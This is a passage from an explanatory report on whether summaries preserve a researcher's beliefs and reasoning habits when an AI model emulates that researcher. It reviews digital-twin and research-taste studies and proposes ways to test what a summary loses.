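The obvious fix is to count the researcher's own words as a source. Min and Chen note that a longer conversation would need something similar for earlier user messages, although they haven't tested it. An emulated researcher will form opinions while it works, and some of them will be the model's default answers. If a summary attributes one of these to the researcher, later summaries will present it as established. A filter that requires every belief to be traceable to something the researcher wrote would catch this, and the software could label the untraceable opinions as the emulation's instead of deleting them.

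### Choosing what to store

A builder can reduce repeated loss in several ways:

| Choice | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recent stretch word for word | The latest exchanges | The next summary replaces them |
| Protected passages | Chosen lines, in every round | Someone has to choose them, and they can go out of date |
| Full log with a search tool | Everything | The model has to know when to look, and what for |
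| Longer summaries | More of everything | They fill the window, and each round still shortens them |

Keeping the most recent part of the record is easy and common. CompactionRL, for example, keeps the last two exchanges. Keeping recent material helps an agent continue what it was doing but only delays the loss of older material. The shortened extract in Woolford and Suzuki's test also kept a recent part of the record, and it preserved the decision no better than an ordinary summary.

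Protected passages avoid the repeated loss because no model rewrites them. *ConCise* does this for research tasks by adding each round's conclusions to a list and never summarizing the list again. The list gets longer with every round, but a researcher's distinctive beliefs may not need much room. Five hundred lines as long as line 1 would take about 8,000 words, or roughly 1 percent of a million-token window. If the researcher later raises the 30 percent estimate to 60, the builder can add a dated line below the old one to preserve the change of mind as well.

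The software should put these passages into the window itself. When Saha stored the ten facts outside the conversation and had the software insert them after every compaction, they arrived all 138 times, although the final summary contained none of them. In a different test, an agent could look up four useful notes with a memory tool but never tried to in 114 turns. Saha was testing his own software, and the second result comes from a single run.

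The agents that Woolford and Suzuki studied used their search tool mostly to find the exact output of earlier commands. With the best method, agents searched in 26 of 35 runs, making 37 searches in total, but only eight of these were for earlier decisions. Six of the eight returned the original plan, and in five of those six runs the agent then kept to it. When Woolford and Suzuki removed the instructions that explained what was missing and how to recover it, no agent searched for earlier decisions. A full log is therefore a valuable backup, but an emulated researcher who doesn't know that a reason is missing is unlikely to search for it.

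Searching also takes time, because the model has to process the recovered text again. Chai and colleagues avoid this reprocessing by storing the model's internal calculations for the old text and loading the relevant parts when the agent needs them. On a set of long coding tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.8 percent with compaction alone to 48.4 percent. The method works only if the builder runs the model and can access those calculations.

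Longer summaries are the simplest option, but they leave less room for current work, and the models that Cim and colleagues tested did not reliably write more when asked. Summarizing in blocks produces more text, but that text will still be summarized and shortened in a later round.

The timing of a summary also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, had a small model summarize its work at fixed intervals while it solved mathematics problems. Of the answers that changed between right and wrong after a summary, 40.4 percent went from right to wrong. Results improved when the model followed a short set of rules to summarize after finishing part of the problem and to wait during a derivation. For a researcher's log, the equivalent would be to wait to summarize until the entry records both a decision and its reason.

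A builder who keeps the full log can also write every new summary from the original entries instead of from the last summary, so that errors in one summary don't carry over into later ones. This requires reading the whole log each time. For a record as long as Turchin's files, about 1.1 million tokens, ten summaries would mean reading 11 million tokens. It also doesn't fix the running summary's other weakness, because a model that treats a reason as unimportant may leave it out of all ten.

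## Testing whether a person's beliefs survive a summary

The checks so far compare a summary with its source. A more direct test compares a model's answers with the person's. A builder gives the model the full record, asks it questions the person has already answered, and then repeats the test with only the summary. If the model's answers become less like the person's, the summary has lost something the model needed.

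### Interviews turned into bullet points

Park, Zou and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and published a version with a newer model in November 2026. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on social issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then took several surveys, including the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and work, and took them again two weeks later.

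Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview transcript and predicted their answers to 150 GSS questions. Park and colleagues had already removed 27 questions that closely resembled ones from the interview. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

They then removed information from the interview transcripts in two ways. In one test, they had GPT-4o reduce each transcript to bullet points, which kept facts such as "married twice" but dropped most of the person's wording. In the other, they randomly deleted 80 percent of the questions and answers in each interview. For comparison, they gave another version of the simulation only the person's age, sex, race, party and ideology.

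| What the model had | GSS answers matched | Share of the interview's advantage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 74% |
| Bullet-point summary | 68.7% | 91% |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 100% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

The last column divides each version's lead over demographics by the full interview's lead:

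share kept = (accuracy with the summary − accuracy with demographics) ÷ (accuracy with the full interview − accuracy with demographics)

Using the summaries lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 0.9). The bullet points removed most of the wording, so this also suggests that a person's way of speaking does little to help a model predict multiple-choice answers. In an earlier run with GPT-4o and 100 participants, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 64.0 to 63.4 percent. Several of the researchers have a stake in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they collected the data before the company existed.

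The random deletions make the result less impressive, because they removed four fifths of each interview and still kept 74 percent of the advantage. Most of the information needed to answer these questions was either repeated in the interview or easy to infer from other parts of it.

### Survey answers turned into summaries

Other studies have found larger losses. They usually call a model that answers as one real person a "digital twin". In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions and held back 88 of them for testing. The test questions came from classic experiments on biases in judgment and from a survey about buying 40 products. GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7 percent when given all of a person's other answers and 68.0 percent when given a summary of them. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent, and the people themselves scored 81.7 percent on a retest.

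The summary therefore kept about 71 percent of the full record's advantage over random guessing. By the same measure, Park and colleagues' summaries kept 98 percent, because random guessing on their questions scored only 35 percent.

Toubia and colleagues also tried giving the model the summary and the full record together. Accuracy fell from 70.5 percent with the record alone to 67.9 percent with both. The model may have relied on the summary and given less weight to the record. The summary's omissions can't explain the drop, because the missing facts were still in the prompt. These were initial tests, and the published comparison has no margins of error, but they are a reason for builders to check whether adding a summary helps a model that already has the full record.

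Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, compared summaries with raw answers from 500 people in a long-running German survey. Three open models predicted the answers to 183 questions, with and without reasoning first. The table shows accuracy and correlation when the models had all the available information. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others in the survey also did so in the simulation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

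| Model | Accuracy, summary | Accuracy, raw answers | Correlation, summary | Correlation, raw answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 75.9% | 76.2% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3, reasoning | 74.3% | 76.7% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 72.5% | 77.3% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 70.3% | 78.8% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 | 65.7% | 75.5% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Ministral 3, reasoning | 67.8% | 75.6% | 0.51 | 0.49 |

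The model was more accurate with raw answers than with summaries in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 9.8 points. But in three of the six, summaries helped it tell people apart slightly better. So some of the advantage of raw answers may have come from showing the model how the survey's questions and answer scales worked, rather than from details about the person.

### Profiles that beat the full record

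A short profile can also work better than the text it came from. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) turned the survey answers of 100 Twin-2K-500 participants into three-part profiles covering each person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. These profiles outperformed the full transcripts by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 with GPT-5.4 mini.

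Most of the gain came from the questions about buying products, which made up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 test tasks equally, the advantage remained statistically significant only for GPT-5.4 mini. The profile's section on values helped most. Adding it to the other two sections raised accuracy by 1.44 points with nano and 1.22 with mini. Adding the section on decision-making produced no significant overall gain. Removing the headings made no detectable difference, so the benefit probably came from the profile's content rather than its format.

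*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used an even narrower profile. A program searched for traits that predict whether someone will buy a product and selected two, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, drawing the evidence for both from seven survey questions. For people and products the program had not seen, GPT-5.4 nano correctly predicted 62.3 percent of purchase decisions with this profile and 57.3 percent with the full transcript. When the same people answered the questions again, the figures were 62.6 and 55.8 percent.

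Supplying seven well-chosen answers helped more than supplying all of them, but the program had read examples of the test questions before choosing. The seven answers that best predict whether someone will buy fruit juice would be little help in predicting their politics, and a profile of a researcher has to work for questions nobody has thought of yet.

### Hundreds of answers and 14 demographic facts

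If a model makes poor use of a person's full record, replacing the record with a summary loses little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared the participants' responses on 164 measures with those of their digital twins.

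| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Using 500 answers was not significantly more accurate than using 14 demographic facts, and only 1.4 points more accurate than using no information. The correlation was about a third higher with the full record than with demographics, but still low.

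*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) suggests a reason. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated people from the attributes of real participants in the European Social Survey, then asked them 15 questions about attitudes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simulated answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with those attributes, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answers. With GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. The models tended to give the answer typical of people with a given description, and real people often differ from others who share their description.

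When Suchecki and Florès removed the attribute that most influenced a model's answers to a question, the next most influential one took over for 13 of the 15 questions. This could make omissions from a summary hard to notice, because the model may answer just as readily from the remaining attributes.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different kinds of records. People repeat themselves in a two-hour interview, and much of what they say has no bearing on any particular survey question. In Park and colleagues' earlier run with GPT-4o, deleting 60 percent of each interview did no measurable harm. A list of survey answers has less padding, so summarizing it means dropping or merging actual answers. A researcher's log probably mixes repetition with reasons that appear only once.

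They also asked different questions. Park and colleagues gave their survey-based simulations a person's answers to other GSS questions, some on closely related subjects. In the GPT-4o run, hiding the whole block of related questions reduced accuracy from 64.3 to 60.2 percent. The questions in the new studies by Peng and colleagues were further from anything in the record. A summary will look better on a test of things it mentions than on a test of opinions the model has to infer.

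The scoring methods make the numbers hard to compare. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the GSS, while Toubia, Peng, Kinzinger and their colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on numerical scales:

score = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ the range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent. This partial credit is reasonable for a single answer, but it rewards a model for always choosing the middle. If people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, a model that always answered 4 would score 71 percent with partial credit and 14 percent on exact matches. This is partly why Peng and colleagues' figures are close together.

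Correlations can also overstate how well a simulation captures an individual. Park and colleagues tested how well the simulations predicted five personality traits. Within each person, the interview simulations had a correlation of 0.83 with the real scores. But most people have similar patterns, such as scoring higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a simulation can get much of the pattern right without information about that individual. Demographics alone reached 0.73. When Park and colleagues instead compared people with one another on each trait, the interview simulations' correlation was 0.56.

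### What the 91 percent measures

A summary that keeps 91 percent of an interview's advantage could still lose a large share of someone's opinions. Park and colleagues divided the 150 GSS questions into four themes, and most of the interview's advantage came from questions about facts and personal circumstances:

| Theme | Questions | Accuracy, demographics | Accuracy, full interview |
|---|---|---|---|
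| Political attitudes and voting | 67 | 62% | 67% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 30 | 61% | 65% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class | 18 | 45% | 66% |
| Facts and behavior | 35 | 65% | 80% |

The last two themes contain about a third of the questions but account for about two thirds of the interview's advantage. Bullet points keep facts such as a person's marital status or job well. A summary that kept all of the advantage on facts and self-descriptions but none on attitudes would still keep about two thirds of the total.

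The actual summaries did much better than that. If all their loss were on the attitude questions, they would have lost about a quarter of what the interviews added there. The breakdown by theme does not include the summaries, so their loss on attitudes could be smaller, or larger if they did better than the interviews on facts.

Another weakness of overall accuracy is that a model can get most of its score without any information about the person. Giving every participant the sample's most common answer to each question scores 59.3 percent, almost as much as the demographic simulation. A simulation based on a profile that makes a researcher sound like everyone else will therefore still answer many questions correctly.

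*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also found this problem. The strongest predictor of whether GPT-5.4 would match an individual's answer was how much people's answers to that question varied. Models did best on questions where answers varied least, and those questions reveal the least about a person.

### Departures from the default answer

A better test separates the questions where the person gives the model's default answer from those where they don't. Park and colleagues found the default answers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same prompt with no information about anyone. They did this 200 times, and the model gave the same answer every time on 83 percent of the questions.

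The demographic simulation gave the default answer 75 percent of the time and matched the real person only 61 percent of the time. With both an interview and survey answers, the simulation's rate of default answers was 64 percent, and its rate of matching the person was 73 percent.

Park and colleagues also checked how often a simulation matched the person when it departed from the default. The rate was 49 percent with demographics alone, 62 percent with an interview, and 67 percent with an interview and survey answers. When a simulation built from interviews or surveys departed from the default, the default would have been right at most 25 percent of the time, so most of these departures reflected something real about the person.

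These percentages measure how often the model is right when it departs. They don't measure how many of the person's own departures it finds. For an emulated researcher, the second question matters more:

distinctive beliefs recovered = questions on which the person departs from the default and the model matches the person ÷ all questions on which the person departs from the default

By a rough estimate from the published averages, participants gave the default answer to about 57 of every 100 questions and departed from it on the other 43.

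| Per 100 questions | Demographics only | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person | 61 | 73 |
| Departures from the default | 25 | 36 |
| Departures that match the person | 12 | 24 |
| Share of the person's 43 departures recovered | 28% | 56% |

Overall accuracy rises by a fifth between the two columns, while the number of distinctive answers recovered doubles. Even the richer simulation missed nearly half of the distinctive answers. Some of those misses were unavoidable, because participants changed about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks.

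Park and colleagues did not include the bullet-point summaries in this analysis. Their 91 percent is good evidence that a summary can preserve overall accuracy, but it doesn't show how many distinctive beliefs a summary loses.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher answers 100 questions and gives the model's default answer to 65 of them. A builder then asks the model the same questions, once with the full record and once with a summary:

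| | No record | Summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 65 shared answers | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| Matches on the 35 distinctive answers | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Distinctive beliefs recovered | 0% | 37% | 57% |

Accuracy falls by only five points with the summary, which many builders would accept for a much shorter text. But the model now recovers 13 of the beliefs that distinguish this researcher from the default instead of 20, a loss of about a third. It also gets two more of the 65 shared answers right, because with less information about the person it gives the default answer more often, and on those questions the default is correct.

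The share of departures that match the person would not show this loss. Suppose all 100 questions have yes-or-no answers. With the full record, the model departs from the default 25 times, and 20 of those departures match the person, or 80 percent. With the summary, it departs 16 times and 13 match, or 81 percent. The summary looks slightly better than the record by this measure because it mostly makes the model depart less often.

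A builder should still report both figures, because a model could recover more of a person's distinctive beliefs by disagreeing with the default at every opportunity. A smaller share of its departures from the default would then be correct.

### Running the test on a researcher

Apart from a benchmark of 217 researchers that concerns their habits of reasoning, the evidence comes from members of the public answering general surveys. A builder can adapt the method to one researcher's beliefs:

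1. Finish the summary before writing the questions, or have different people do the two jobs. Otherwise the summary may cover exactly what the test asks about.
2. Write questions about the researcher's field that have definite answers, such as a choice between explanations or a probability. Include some that the record answers directly and some that require inference.
3. Have the researcher answer without seeing the model's answers, then again about two weeks later. Drop the questions on which the answer changes.
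4. Put the same questions to several colleagues, and to the model with no record. Run the model several times and take its most common answer as the default.
5. Mark the questions on which the researcher departs from the default, and those on which the researcher also departs from most colleagues.
6. Give the same model the full record and the summary in separate runs. Compare overall accuracy, the distinctive beliefs recovered, and the share of departures that match the researcher.

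The retest is especially important because the test selects unusual answers. Someone who misreads a question or chooses carelessly will often depart from the default by accident, and a model should not lose points for failing to predict these accidents. Requiring the same answer twice removes many of them.

The researcher's colleagues serve the same purpose as demographics in the survey studies. A belief may be unusual for the model but standard in the researcher's laboratory, and the model might then infer it from the laboratory's name alone. Park and colleagues made a similar check. Given an interview and survey answers, the simulation matched the person's answers 73 percent of the time and the demographic simulation's answers for that person 69 percent of the time. That gap of about four points is much smaller than the ten-point gap between the person and the default, so much of what looks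 individual compared with a bare model is typical of a group.

Here is how four questions about the example record might come out. The answers are invented where the record doesn't supply them.

| Question | Default answer | Most colleagues | Researcher | Model with the first summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the probe result hold outside the two models? | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
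| What does the probe read? | Belief | Belief | The prompt's tone | Belief |
| Would a larger dataset be better for this study? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is a rerun with shuffled labels worthwhile? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first invented summary recovers none of the three distinctive beliefs. Its only correct answer is about the rerun, which the model would have recommended anyway. The second, which gives the 30 percent estimate and the view about tone, would recover two. It would miss the opinion about the dataset because it doesn't mention the abandoned plan.

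If a test consisted mostly of questions like the one about the rerun, both summaries would score well. The test still needs some shared questions to check whether the model agrees with the researcher on ordinary matters, because a profile can make a model too contrarian.

With a single researcher, the numbers will be small. For example, a summary might recover seven fewer of 35 distinctive answers than the full record does. If it loses seven and gains none, a difference this lopsided would arise by chance about once in 64 tests. If it loses nine and gains two, the net loss is the same, but chance would produce such a split about once in 15 tests. A builder should therefore compare the answers question by question, repeat the model runs, and write more questions if the result is close.

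The result also applies only to the model the builder tested. A new model may have different default answers, so a belief that was safe to omit before could differ from the new default. A builder who keeps the questions and the researcher's answers can rerun the test whenever the model changes, although the researcher may have to update some answers too.

The test should cover choices as well as opinions. Park and colleagues found that richer records did not improve predictions of what people would do in five games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with an interview and survey answers. A model that can reproduce a researcher's stated views may still choose different experiments than the researcher would.

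The most useful output for a builder is the list of questions that the model got right with the full record but wrong with the summary. Each one points to something in the record that the summary should probably include. After adding the missing material, the builder needs new questions before testing again, because the summary now contains the answers to the old ones.

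## Testing whether a researcher's habits of reasoning survive

The record can already contain the answers to questions about beliefs. A reasoning habit is a recurring way of framing problems, weighing options or testing claims, and it shows when the person meets a new problem. If a builder asks an emulated researcher how it checks metrics, the model can copy line 5 of the example record: "Before trusting a metric I look for a case it should fail on." The same model might then accept the next metric because the numbers look good.

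A test of reasoning habits must use problems that the record doesn't cover and compare what the model does with what the researcher did. Survey-based simulations mostly deal with opinions and personal facts, so they reveal little about how a researcher reasons.

### Five parts of a researcher's thinking

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, built such a test from 3,422 papers by 217 prominent AI researchers. They grouped each researcher's papers by topic. The earlier topics served as the record and the latest topic as the test, typically about two years later. A model read the problem behind one of the latest papers and wrote its own approach and solution. A judge then scored how well the solution fitted the researcher's usual way of thinking on five dimensions:

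- **Founding premise** is how the researcher frames problems. For example, someone may keep finding research questions in noisy data.
- **Strategic preference** is what the researcher favors when goals conflict, such as a general theory over a practical application.
- **Logic** is how the researcher gets from a problem to a solution. One person may always start by turning a complex problem into symbols.
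- **Keywords** are favorite terms, such as "feature manifold" where others write "embedding space".
- **Avoided approaches** are methods the researcher has criticized. Someone who objects to brute-force fitting should not propose collecting data and training on it without a theory.

Line 5 of the example record mainly shows the researcher's logic. Line 4 shows an approach the researcher avoids, dropping a larger dataset because it would hide a failure. Keywords belong more to voice than to reasoning.

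A language model first described the researcher's pattern on each dimension, using the test paper and earlier ones. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored the solution from 1 to 5. A 5 means the solution reproduces the pattern perfectly, and a 3 means it is valid but could have been written by anyone in the field.

### How much a researcher's history helped

Each model took the test under four conditions: with no history, with two papers by other authors, with two of the researcher's earlier papers, and with two of the researcher's recent papers on the test paper's topic. A fifth condition, which gave the model the test paper's own motivation and core idea, set an upper limit. The table gives the scores for premise and logic.

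| What the model had | GPT-5.1, premise | GPT-5.1, logic | Claude Haiku 4.5, premise | Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | Qwen3 8B, premise | Qwen3 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 4.16 | 4.12 | 3.70 | 3.65 | 3.51 | 3.44 |
| Other authors' papers | 4.08 | 4.00 | 3.56 | 3.57 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Researcher's earlier papers | 4.26 | 4.14 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| Researcher's recent papers, same topic | 4.51 | 4.34 | 4.17 | 4.10 | 4.07 | 3.96 |
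| The test paper's core idea | 4.64 | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.21 | 4.29 | 4.08 |

The researcher's earlier papers raised the score for logic only a little, by 0.02 points for GPT-5.1, 0.01 for Qwen3 8B and 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Recent papers on the same topic raised it by 0.22 to 0.52 points, but a model could achieve that by borrowing methods from a closely related paper.

Gu and colleagues emphasize that models scored better with a researcher's own papers than with other authors' papers, which they take as a sign that models respond to who the author is. But part of that gap exists because other authors' papers made scores worse than no papers at all, so comparing the researcher's own papers with no papers is more informative.

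The scores also seem too high. GPT-5.1 scored 4.12 for logic with no information about the researcher, although a 4 is supposed to mean that a solution captures the researcher's main patterns. The judge may have rewarded competent work whether or not it resembled the researcher's, or the published papers may have been in GPT-5.1's training data.

Human raters were much stricter. Three senior PhD students sorted 100 solutions from each setup into four groups:

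| Rating | GPT-5.1, earlier papers | GPT-5.1, recent papers | Qwen3 235B, earlier papers | Qwen3 235B, recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation to the researcher's thinking | 9% | 3% | 11% | 3% |
| Simple imitation of past work | 51% | 26% | 58% | 35% |
| Failed attempt to think like the researcher | 38% | 67% | 31% | 60% |
| Successful transfer of a thinking pattern | 2% | 4% | 0% | 1% |

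The raters agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43), so the distinction between imitation and a failed attempt is unclear. But successes were rare in every column. When given earlier papers, the models often copied a method or an experimental setup from them, or ignored them.

### Training on everyone at once

Gu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on researchers' writings can copy the researchers, using two small models. Training a separate copy for each researcher hardly changed the logic scores. Training one model on all the researchers together, with a short profile to identify each author, lowered the scores from 3.44 to 2.59 for Qwen3 8B and from 3.00 to 2.72 for Llama 3.1 8B. At the same time, the solutions came to share more words with the real papers.

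Gu and colleagues conclude that training on many people averages out their individual patterns. The solutions may also have become worse in general, because the judge also found their content less similar to that of the real papers. A builder who measured only shared words would have thought the training had succeeded.

### Describing habits in a profile

One method that used a written profile did much better. A model drafted a solution, revised it with passages from the researcher's earlier papers, and then rewrote it to fit a profile of the researcher under the same five headings. Qwen3 8B's score for logic rose to 3.97, about what it scored with recent papers on the same topic. Llama 3.1 8B reached 3.24, compared with 2.98 when it was given only the earlier papers.

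A short description of a researcher's habits may therefore help a model more than papers in which the habits are only implicit. The evidence is weak, though, because the profile had the same headings as the scoring, which makes a high score easier to get, and the method changed several things at once.

The profile's author would still have to notice the habits. Gu and colleagues compared what GPT-5-nano and PhD students extracted from 199 introductions. The model's extracts contained 67 percent of the text the students had chosen as background, but only 54 percent of the text they had chosen as motivation, which explains why a problem deserves work. Some of the difference reflects disagreement over what counts as motivation, since the model's motivation extracts also included more text the students had not chosen than its background extracts did.

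Published introductions are an imperfect proxy for how a researcher thinks, because coauthors, revisions and the conventions of a field also shape them. The models read only two past papers at a time, so the study doesn't show what they could do with a researcher's full record. Newer models have since overtaken all the models it tested.

### Why the test needs the full record

GPT-5.1 scores 4.12 for logic with no history and only 4.14 with a researcher's earlier papers. Suppose a builder replaces those papers with a summary and the score falls back to 4.12. That doesn't show that the summary lost the researcher's habits of reasoning, because the papers themselves barely raised the score.

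A test of habits therefore needs the same three versions as a test of beliefs: no record, the summary and the full record. If the full record does no better than no record, the test can't detect what the summary lost.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each chose between two research proposals 25 times, and GPT-5.5 predicted each researcher's last 10 choices from the first 15. It scored 0.479 with the 15 choices in its prompt and 0.481 with a profile that summarized them. A prediction counted only if the model made it with the proposals in either order, and choices the researchers felt sure about counted for more. Picking one proposal from each pair at random and sticking with it would score about 0.5. The summary did not measurably lower the score, but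 there was no visible advantage to lose, because the model did no better than random picking even with the full record.

Fan and colleagues also built a model of what researchers prefer in general. It scored 0.680 without using any of an individual researcher's choices and 0.693 after adapting to them, a gain of about one more correct prediction across the 70 test choices. The researchers still differed, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. So a good score on research decisions can come almost entirely from judgment that researchers share.

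### A benchmark of shared judgment

Anthropic's benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is designed to measure shared judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The model being tested has to identify which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

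Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on 53 percent of pairs, barely more than chance. To get more dependable labels, Baig and colleagues kept pairs only if a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They chose these filters because the filters raised agreement. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels for the final 92 pairs 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent.

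Filtering a benchmark for agreement is a sensible way to test whether models can judge safety research in general, but it works badly for testing an emulated researcher. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A benchmark should remove misreadings, but filtering for agreement also tends to remove the other two kinds of disagreement, which are part of what makes one researcher's judgment different from another's.

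Suppose one pair consisted of the probe study on a small dataset and the same study on a larger one, and the researchers agreed that the version with the larger dataset was better. An emulated researcher that had lost line 4 of the example record would score the point, while one that still had line 4 would probably choose the smaller dataset and not score.

Some individual judgment remains in the benchmark. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers disagreed with the label, and one person supplied about 40 percent of all labels. The standard prompt asks the model to predict a specific reviewer's judgment but includes nothing that reviewer wrote or chose. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the reviewers' past judgments, Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59 to 66 percent, Claude Opus 5's fell from 51 to 41 percent, and Fable 5's barely changed. With so few pairs, these changes could be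 noise. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a reviewer liked.

Another study, *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of a researcher's judgment is individual. It had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 research ideas each, then trained a separate model to predict each person's preferences. For the first researcher, the matching model ordered 76.6 percent of pairs correctly and the other researcher's model 74.7 percent. For the second, the figures were 80.0 and 74.6 percent. Using the right person's model therefore improved accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

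Models trained on ratings by three language models did much worse at predicting the two people, at 46 to 67 percent. They also received somewhat different input, which may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that an emulation's taste could become much less like a language model's just by learning what human researchers have in common, without learning anything about the person it is supposed to copy.

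### What nobody has tested

To find out which losses damage a researcher's habits, someone would have to remove one kind of content at a time from the record and see how the emulation's choices on later problems change. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though several studies contain parts of it.

*ACTOR* (2026) used the most similar method, but with literary characters. It removed a character's profile, recent memories or long-term memories from the prompt, then measured how accurately models picked the character's choices. Removing the profile or the recent memories made all three models less accurate. Removing the long-term memories made little difference, perhaps because the profile already covered much of the same material.

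*Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of removing only style, by paraphrasing the conversation a model read before imitating a Twitter user. Fifteen people compared the imitation with the user's real reply. When the model had read the original conversation, 33 percent thought the imitation sounded more like the user and 47 percent chose the real reply. When it had read the paraphrase, nobody chose the imitation and 93 percent chose the real reply. This small test shows that paraphrasing can remove a person's voice, but it did not measure whether paraphrasing changes decisions.

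*MirrorMind* (2025) tested models on the later work of 20 researchers, using their publication histories. The models had to pick keywords from each person's next paper, which tests whether they can predict its topic but not how the person would approach it. Fan and colleagues compared a full record with a summary but didn't separate the kinds of content a summary can lose.

### Removing one loss at a time

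A builder could run the missing test like this:

1. Choose a cutoff date. Everything the researcher wrote before it is the record, and decisions on new problems after it are the test. Leave out decisions that the model may have read about in training.
2. Describe each problem as it stood before the researcher decided, without the outcome.
3. Make five copies of the record, each without one kind of content: hedges, limits, dissent, reasons or style. Change as little else as possible.
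4. Run the same model several times on each problem with every copy. Also run it with the full record, no record, a colleague's record, and a copy that has lost a similar amount of text at random.
5. Put all of the model's choices into neutral wording, so that style doesn't reveal which copy it had.
6. Have judges compare the choices with the researcher's own, without telling them which copy produced which choice.

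The colleague's record shows how much of the score comes from shared judgment, while the random deletions show how much of a drop comes from having less text, regardless of what was removed.

Lines 4 and 5 of the example record would change in only two of the five copies:

| Copy | Line 4 | Line 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | "I dropped the larger-dataset plan because it would hide the failure I want to see." | "Before trusting a metric I look for a case it should fail on." |
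| Without reasons | "I dropped the larger-dataset plan." | "I look for cases that metrics should fail on." |
| Without style | "The researcher dropped the larger-dataset plan because it would hide the failure of interest." | "The researcher looks for a case that a metric should fail on before trusting it." |
| Without hedges, limits or dissent | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Suppose six months later the researcher is testing software that detects sabotaged code. A colleague offers 50,000 labeled examples and a new score for ranking the detectors. The researcher turns down the examples because a rare kind of sabotage would disappear in the average. Before using the score, the researcher tries it on a detector that flags files at random, which should score badly.

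Neither sabotage nor this score appears in the old log, so the model can't copy the answers. With the full record, it has the reasoning it needs for both choices. Without the reasons, it can learn from line 4 only that the researcher once dropped a plan in a different study, and it will probably accept the 50,000 examples.

Judges should score the reason separately from the choice. A model that rejected the examples because it expected labeling errors would match the researcher's choice but not the reason for it.

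The effect of each loss is then a simple difference:

effect of a loss = matches after random deletion − matches after that loss

Suppose we test the model on 60 of the researcher's later decisions. It matches the researcher on 24 with no record, 39 with the full record, 37 after random deletion, 36 with style removed and 28 with reasons removed. Compared with random deletion, removing style loses one more match and removing reasons loses nine more. If the model had also matched only 24 with the full record, we could learn little about the losses from the other figures.

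Small samples would be a serious problem. When Gu, Lin and colleagues asked their two PhD researchers to compare ideas from a model trained on their own taste with ideas from GPT-4.1, one preferred their own model's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. A fair coin would land heads at least 19 times in 30 about one time in ten. Testing five losses would also make a false alarm more likely. If each comparison has a 5 percent risk of one and the comparisons are independent, the risk of at least one is 23 percent.

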